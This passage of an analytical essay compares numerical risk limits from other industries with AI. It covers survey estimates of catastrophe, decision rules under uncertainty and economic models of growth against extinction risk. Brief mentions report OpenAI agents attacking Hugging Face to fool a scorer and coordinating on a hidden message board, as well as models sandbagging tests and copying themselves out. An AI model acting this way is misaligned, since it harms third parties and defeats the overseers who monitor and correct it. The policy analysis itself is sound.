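This target is set per flight hour and the British limit of 1 in 10,000 is set per year, which makes the target look far stricter. A pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year in an aircraft that only just meets the target for all 100 failures has a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 from them. Any limit for AI would also need a unit, such as a model, a company, a month or a year, and companies could make the same risk look large or small by changing the unit.

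Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Designers reach the target mainly by combining safeguards. If three systems fail independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Under FAA guidance, the aircraft should also survive any single failure. AI developers have safeguards too, but it is hard to show that they would fail independently. For example, three AI monitors built from the same model may all miss the same trick.

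### Stricter limits for larger disasters

Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. They plot the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people and draw a line that an installation should stay below. The line slopes downwards because larger disasters have to be rarer.

HSE regards an accident that would kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion goes back to a study of the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers decided after some improvements that the risk was just tolerable. We can extend it to other death tolls with a formula:

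*F*(*N*) = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / *N*)ᵃ.

The exponent *a* measures how much worse people consider one large disaster than many small ones. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 20 times rarer than one that kills 50, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. If *a* is 2, it must be 400 times rarer, so the limit is 1 in 2 million a year.

Limits also differ widely between countries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of how often regulators accept an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British standard for transporting dangerous substances allowed a frequency of 1 in a million a year, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels allowed 1 in 100 billion. These rules cover different activities, but a government that wanted to copy other industries' limits would have to choose between numbers that differ by a factor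 of 100,000.

| Limit or goal | What it applies to | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British limit for the public | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | Death of an individual | 1 in a million a year |
| British limit for a major industrial site | One accident that kills at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
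| US nuclear goal | Prompt death of an average person near a plant | 0.1 per cent of the risk from other accidents |
| US aviation target | Each possible catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

### A worked example

Suppose frontier AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Some researchers have given estimates of about this size, while others consider the danger far smaller. To compare the figure with a yearly limit, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is the same every year, it is

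1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 per cent a year. That is roughly 100 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so AI would roughly double everyone's chance of dying in any given year. To meet the limit, the ten-year risk would have to be no more than about 0.1 per cent.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is would also disagree about which risk band it falls into. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 1 in 100,000 gets a hazard rate of about 1 in a million per year and could call it broadly acceptable. They can use the limit to see what their estimates imply, but not to settle whose estimate is right.

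The comparison also favors AI too much, because the British figure is a limit on each individual's risk. If eight billion people each faced a separate annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 800,000 would die each year, and the survivors could try to find out why. If they all shared the same risk, nobody would die in most years, but eventually everyone might die at once. Each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, but only the shared risk could end humanity. A limit for extinction should therefore be stricter than the limit for an individual, though this argument doesn't establish how much stricter.

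### Why the limits don't transfer easily

Regulators of other industries can learn from a long record of failures, but frontier AI has no such record for catastrophes. A few years without one would be little evidence of safety, just as a few quiet years were little evidence about the pause on gain-of-function research. As a rule of thumb, if there are no disasters in *n* independent years, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

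Nuclear plants have had too few disasters for engineers to estimate the risk from past accidents, so they study the plant's parts instead. This works less well for AI because researchers don't understand its parts well enough. Unlike a plant's parts, AI agents can also try to cheat the tests used to check them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to fool a scorer. Koessler and colleagues add that neither companies nor governments have all the information needed for an estimate, because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

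Other industries can usually put an upper bound on the worst case. A cloud of chlorine can reach only a limited number of houses, and engineers can estimate how many people live in them. HSE warns that its criterion for multiple deaths may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. Extending the formula to eight billion deaths despite this warning gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year when *a* is 1, and a limit more than 100 million times stricter when *a* is 2. Nobody could show that any technology, or a ban on AI, met either limit.

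Perhaps the risk of extinction shouldn't have a numerical limit of this kind. HSE recognises that society may reject some hazards because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. But rejecting every hazard that could conceivably cause extinction raises the same difficulties as the strongest precautionary rules.

AI's benefits are uncertain as well. To estimate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, maritime regulators looked at aviation and used company revenues to measure the benefits of flying. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science. And if a regulator put AI in the unacceptable band, HSE's approach would normally exclude it whatever the benefits. That makes sense for a factory whose products people can get elsewhere, but it is harder to defend for a technology that might cure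 major diseases.

The limits are still useful. They show that societies have usually required the risks from technologies imposed on the public to be very small, and anyone who wants to accept a much larger risk from AI should explain why AI should be an exception. The limits are also much easier to apply to an AI system that controls a chemical plant, because its failures would resemble other industrial accidents.

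### Letting risk thresholds inform capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most of the thresholds companies have published are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Testing for that ability is easier than estimating the probability of an attack, but the threshold doesn't show how much risk the company has accepted.

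Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose to connect the two. Their method is roughly this:

1. A government or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Experts build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI capability to a particular harm.
3. They estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
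4. The developer uses that level as its capability threshold and tests its models against it.

Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty biological attack because of a new model. Experts guess that 50 people a year would attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success without AI. If the model raised that chance to two in a million, the extra risk would be about 1 in 20,000, within the limit. If it raised the chance to five in a million, the extra risk would be about 1 in 5,000, and the developer would need safeguards that removed at least half of it. The capability threshold is therefore between these two levels of help. But this result depends on the number of would-be attackers, which nobody knows. If there were 500 instead of 50, even the weaker model would exceed the limit.

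Koessler and colleagues accept that such estimates are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They still see several advantages in having thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a government can treat cyberattacks and pandemics consistently. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards. And a company that has set its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

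This last advantage is weaker than it looks because a company that can't change its limit can still change its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues recognise this problem, and suggest that outside assessors could check the figures, or that different people could estimate different stages of an attack without knowing the total. If the threshold only informs the decision, the company can also go ahead after crossing it and explain why. The proposal would be stronger if a company that crossed the threshold had to notify a regulator with the power to stop it, which is one of the options they discuss.

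Somebody also has to divide the acceptable risk among developers and kinds of risk. American rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers at launch, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a society accepted a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from AI, and five developers each had four kinds of risk to manage, an equal division would allow each developer 1 in 200,000 for each kind. If every developer used the whole allowance for every kind of risk, the total could be about twenty times the accepted level.

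### Work on numbers since 2024

Companies have been slow to adopt numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a zero on quantifying its risk tolerance, because its policy refers only to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes the phrase "meaningful uplift" in discussions of biological weapons. The concern is real, but two evaluators could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its help is meaningful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes testing any threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict.

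Many developers now judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers choose different baselines, including their own previous models and those of competitors. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, each increase looks small, but after twenty releases the danger could be nearly seven times the original level. A fixed baseline, such as the world before a certain date, would avoid this. Developers might object that holding back a model makes little difference if a rival already sells one just as dangerous, but if they all reason this way, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

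Researchers are also trying to produce better estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on techniques from other industries, including fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. For example, if a test showed that a model could write convincing fraudulent emails, the network would raise the estimated chance that criminals steal a password, and then the chance that they break into a company.

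Cybercrime is a good place to start because attacks are common and many victims record their losses. If the network predicts twice as many break-ins as companies report, researchers can correct it. They can't do this for loss of control over a superintelligent system, where the network would only turn experts' guesses into more precise-looking ones. Regulators may therefore be able to use numerical limits for AI-assisted fraud long before they can use them for extinction risk.

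*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also describes red lines, which prohibit something outright instead of limiting its probability. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons work this way, and neither depends on an estimate of how many people such weapons will kill. A red line for AI might forbid developers from running a system that copies itself to outside computers without permission. Inspectors could check for that without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, but whoever wrote the rule would still have to decide which behaviour was dangerous enough to forbid.

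## How can a risk be judged when its probability is unknown?

A numerical limit on risk helps only people who can estimate the risk. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from less than 0.1 per cent to 75 per cent. People who work on AI call their own guess p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable enough estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

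### What the estimates refer to

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the best-known series of estimates, four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. The latest was conducted in December 2024 and its results were published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

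The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. The experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. They made one estimate assuming that AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by then.

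The highest figure, a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group supposed that a full-speed "takeoff" would last 18 months and carry this risk. A takeoff starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example", not as a forecast, and stressed its uncertainty. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, contrasts the 75 per cent with an estimate by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, of a 25 per cent chance of takeover by 2100. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds a figure from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted.

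| Who, and when | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10 per cent of humanity within five years | By 2030, slow progress | 0.08 per cent |
| Same | Same | By 2030, rapid progress | 1 per cent |
| Same | Same | By 2100, slow progress | 2 per cent |
| Same | Same | By 2100, rapid progress | 10 per cent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10 per cent |
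| MIT's experts, reported in 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10 per cent |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25 per cent |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75 per cent (an example) |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone could accept both of the last two by believing that a full-speed takeoff has a one in three chance this century and that nothing else would lead to a takeover. The figures also cover different periods. If the risk were the same every month, a 75 per cent chance over 18 months would mean a chance of about 7.4 per cent each month, provided no takeover had happened yet. A 25 per cent chance spread evenly from 2022 to 2100 is less than 0.4 per cent a year.

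People can disagree even about what counts as a takeover. AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to say when a takeover becomes irreversible. That point might come when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only when a billion people are dead.

People's estimates also depend on what they expect governments to do. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A low estimate made for that reason depends on the rules being adopted, so it isn't an argument against them.

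Some of the disagreement is real, though. The researchers in the 2024 survey were answering much the same question, but Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of them said 1 per cent or less and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a good reason not to defer to any single expert, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is small.

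### How much weight surveys deserve

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. Only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied, so the figures could in principle be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

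AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that its survey attracts researchers who already worry about AI. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and few people drop out once they have started. In 2023, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. But people who have hardly thought about a question are unlikely to know the answer, so the survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of how dangerous AI is.

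The wording of a survey question can change the results a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and all the answers were given before the attack on Hugging Face.

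AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful study. The numbers do show that some people who work on AI are worried.

### When the argument may be wrong

A developer might offer a detailed argument that a model is very unlikely to escape. In a 2010 article, "Probing the Improbable", Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the argument itself might be mistaken, and that this could matter more than the probability it arrives at. The full probability is

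P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million, a thousand times the figure they calculated. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, so they would do better to have another team check the theory.

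Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. OpenAI made a smaller mistake in July 2026, when it wrongly believed that it had kept its agents apart.

The same reasoning weakens confident predictions of doom. If an argument implies a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were flawed, the overall risk is 68 per cent. Doubt about an argument pulls an extreme estimate towards whatever we would believe without it. There is little agreement about what that is for AI, so we can use the formula to spot overconfidence but not to work out that underlying estimate.

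### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government can let developers proceed with the next model or make them delay it. The values below are invented. "Dangerous" means the model would cause a catastrophe if developers proceeded now.

| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +10 | 100 |
| Delay | 0 | +6 | 4 |

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, proceeding is worth 10 − 110*p* and delay is worth 6 − 6*p*. Delay is better when *p* is above 4/104, or about 3.8 per cent. In general the dividing line is

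*c* / (*c* + *L*),

where *c* is what delay costs if AI is safe and *L* is the loss it prevents if AI is dangerous. If the catastrophe counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the line would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

A government using this rule wouldn't need to know *p* exactly. An adviser who estimated *p* at 10 per cent and one who estimated it at 25 per cent would both recommend delay.

People can want restraint without thinking a catastrophe is likely. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

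The table covers a single model, however, while most surveys ask about all future AI. Someone who expects a total risk of 10 per cent, spread evenly over twenty models, would put each at about 0.5 per cent. Under this rule they could approve all twenty, and so accept the whole 10 per cent.

Maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, favours delay because 0 is better than −100. Minimax regret favours the choice that minimises the most the government could lose by not having chosen the other option. If the government proceeds and AI is dangerous, it ends up 100 worse off than if it had delayed. If it delays and AI is safe, it gives up only 4, so this rule also favours delay. Neither rule uses *p*, so both would favour delay even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

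Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme worth +200 if AI is safe and −400 if it is dangerous. The largest regret from delay rises to 194, because the government might miss out on the 200. The largest regret is 190 from proceeding and 400 from the crash programme, so the rule now recommends proceeding instead of delay.

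The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1989. The decision-maker takes a range of probabilities, works out the lowest expected value of each choice within that range, and picks the choice whose lowest value is highest. With a range of 1 to 25 per cent, the lowest expected value is −17.5 for proceeding and 4.5 for delay, so the decision-maker delays. With a range of 0.1 to 3 per cent, it is 6.7 for proceeding and about 5.8 for delay, so the decision-maker proceeds. This seems more sensible than ignoring probabilities, but somebody has to choose the range. If it includes everyone's estimate, the most pessimistic person effectively makes the decision.

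All these results assume that delay prevents the catastrophe. If a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, delay also gives −100. Proceeding is then never worse than delaying, and it is better if AI is safe, so none of the rules favours delay at any probability.

### The value of waiting for information

The table's values for delay, 0 in one case and 6 in the other, are also correct only if the government finds out in time whether the model is dangerous, and then cancels a dangerous model or releases a safe one late.

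In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why such a chance to learn matters when a choice is irreversible. Flooding a valley for a dam cannot be undone, but a government that waits can still build the dam later, and may learn in the meantime that the valley is worth more than anyone thought. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, known as option value, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

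If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, proceeding now is worth 4.5 on average. Waiting is worth 5.7 if the decision-maker learns the truth and acts on it, but only 0.7 if they learn nothing and proceed anyway. The information is therefore worth 5, and delaying without it would be a mistake.

Real tests are less reliable. In this example, a test that never raised a false alarm would have to catch more than 76 per cent of dangerous models for the delay to be worthwhile. Someone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it, and how.

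Delay can have irreversible effects too. A patient may die before a cure arrives, or a country may never regain a lead it gave up. Option value supports waiting when proceeding would close off more important choices than waiting would.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about where information about its dangers comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes. Under that assumption, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

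Years without a visible accident could build confidence that a technology is safe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a visible accident in half of all years. The chance that it is dangerous falls to 5.3 per cent after one year without an accident and to 2.7 per cent after two, which is below the 3.8 per cent line in the table.

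Joshua Gans objected in a 2025 article that people may learn about a technology's harms only by using it. In the example, if low use meant that a dangerous technology caused a visible accident in only one year in twenty, two years without a visible accident would lower the 10 per cent probability that it is dangerous only to about 9 per cent. Gans found that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption, because problems come to light sooner.

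Both assumptions fit some of the harms of AI. Letting people use a chatbot is a good way to discover that it gives bad medical advice. The release need not be very wide, because a fault that affects one user in 10,000 would turn up about a hundred times among a million users. But it would be a terrible way to learn that a system can take over its developer, so researchers would rather study the models they already have. Some dangerous behaviour, though, may not appear until they build stronger ones.

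*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. The firm knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, and it is more willing to take risks because it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works like this:

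1. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information.
2. It forbids the firm to go further than that.
3. It revises the cap as new evidence arrives.
4. The firm may go as slowly as it likes below the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is within the model's assumptions. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. If the firm knows more and stays below the cap, its private information must be discouraging enough to restrain even a firm that likes risk, so society benefits from its caution. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy later. It would have a reason to abandon a scheme that paid the firm for reaching the cap, because the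 payment would tempt the firm to ignore bad news.

This is a strong argument for a cap that responds to evidence rather than a fixed date or rate. But the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and people can't agree on that number. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's level and enforce the cap. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition.

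In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. People discovered that danger by running the agents, and learned much of what they now know about it by reading the transcripts afterwards.

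### Fat tails

To calculate an expected value, people need probabilities even for disasters far worse than any they have seen. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance, and each disaster ten times larger is five times less likely. The first size contributes 10 expected deaths, the next 20 and the next 40. A disaster that kills a billion people contributes 640, far more than any disaster people are likely to see. If each tenfold increase made a disaster twenty times less likely, the contributions would shrink instead, and we could safely ignore the largest disasters.

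The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in 2009. Limited data leaves scientists unsure how widely the possible outcomes vary, and this uncertainty fattens the tail. Weitzman also assumed that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to remove the risk.

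William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to ruin is strong enough. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinity disappears once the possible loss has a limit, and that a risk with a thin tail can sometimes justify just as much precaution. These objections are convincing against the infinite result, which would also require unlimited spending on asteroid defence. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He thought it showed how heavily a cost-benefit analysis can depend on extreme outcomes that people know very little about.

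Expert forecasts about AI have a fat tail. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by then was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold, but the experts considered it only 12 to 62 times less likely than the smaller event.

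They may be right, because an AI system that could kill millions of people might have no reason to stop there. Or they may find it hard to think about tiny probabilities and write 1 per cent when they mean "very unlikely". If the true figure were 0.005 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the expected deaths would be a thousand times lower. Accident records can't be used to check the estimates, because they contain only small accidents.

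### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in its first full edition in January 2025. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave them unprepared or make protection impossible. The dilemma arises because, with AI, the irreversible step may come before the information does, whereas Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting assumes that the information comes first.

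One response is to set capability thresholds. Officials agree in advance which test result triggers which safeguard, so they don't have to start arguing once the result arrives. But they have to know beforehand what to test for, so thresholds don't protect against a danger that nobody has listed.

General monitoring can reveal dangers that nobody predicted, provided people take strange results seriously. The chemists who warned about refrigerator coolants in 1974 did not predict a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. British scientists found it in 1985 because they had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors.

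AI companies could similarly treat an unexpected result as a warning. AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. A company could publish its forecast before each run and agree to stop if the result fell far outside it, even if nobody could yet identify a harm. This would catch only surprises that show up in measurements, so it might miss one if a model deliberately did badly on tests.

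At OpenAI, a team had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the first alarm, so more data would not have been enough. Monitoring can catch a danger nobody has listed only if someone has the time to investigate anything odd and the authority to stop the work while they do.

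## How much risk would the benefits justify?

Even developers who knew the exact probability of a catastrophe would have to weigh how bad it would be against how good the benefits would be. Economists often put a value on life using revealed preference, such as how much extra pay people want for a dangerous job or how much more they spend on a safer car.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, used such estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, five times as fast as in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year that people use it, there is a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone, a figure Jones says he made up. People can stop using the AI whenever they like.

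A typical American estimate puts the value of a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each year that a 40-year-old has left. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of using the AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than

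10% / 1% = 10

years of consumption. People should therefore start using the AI. But as they grow richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money, so the value of a year of life rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling helps only half as much as the one before.

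Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as they do now. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. When γ is 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 per cent.

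The yearly risk matters as much as γ does. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, the dividing line would be 5 instead of 10. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so the best choice would be not to use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, people run the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. Suppose again that γ is 2. A person's well-being in any year is then 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and could never exceed 7, however rich the person became. If we average over the future and count later years for less, as Jones does, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year gives 6.5 and growth of 10 per cent gives 6.833. The largest risk worth taking is therefore

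1 − 6.5/6.833 ≈ 4.9%.

Even unlimited consumption, starting tomorrow, would justify a risk of only 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7.1 per cent.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

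The acceptable risk rises steeply if AI also halves the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) explains the difference this way: nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people with comfortable lives still want more years to enjoy them. For an individual, dying because of AI is no worse than dying of cancer, so a technology that prevents enough cancer can offset a considerable risk of its own.

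This part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, because Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it. If specialised systems, like those behind rentosertib and the Swedish breast cancer trial, could halve the death rate without the dangerous AI, the only benefit of that AI would be extra consumption, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few per cent.

The same problem affects his most surprising result. Jones asks what happens if people care more about the distant future. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption and no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys more of what they value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer and the population is larger. A society that waited fifty years for a safer version of the AI would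 give the same benefit to nearly all of those generations. The result therefore supports adopting the AI at some point, but hardly bears on whether to adopt it now.

Jones says that waiting for the risk to fall may be the best choice, but his models don't include that option. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends the models to include it. Houlden found an error in his code in August 2025, and his corrected results favour a pause under some assumptions.

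Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that the acceptable risks would then be lower.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them.

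In his main example, people face a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. By his formula, this would lower the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk were 0.5 per cent, the best amount would be 8.3 per cent of GDP a year.

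Jones then varied the assumptions at random. The best amount to spend averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases it was at least 1 per cent, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion a year. None of these estimates gives any weight to future generations.

Of the numbers in this calculation, the value of a life is the most certain and the effectiveness of the spending is the least. Jones assumes that spending one year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99 per cent of the avoidable risk, because nobody knows how effective it would be. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the optimal spending in his model is zero. There may also be too few people who know how to do the research. By this estimate, though, even a 1 per cent risk can justify spending a lot of money.

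### Bostrom's operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make existential risk an academic subject, so many readers did not expect him to argue for hurrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

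He counts only people who are already alive, and at first he counts only their years of life. On average they have about 40 years left. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that level, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

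(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, *x* would have to be below 33 per cent. This second figure is more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to believe in lives of a thousand years. It is also close to Jones's 29 per cent, since both come from weighing years of life against years of life.

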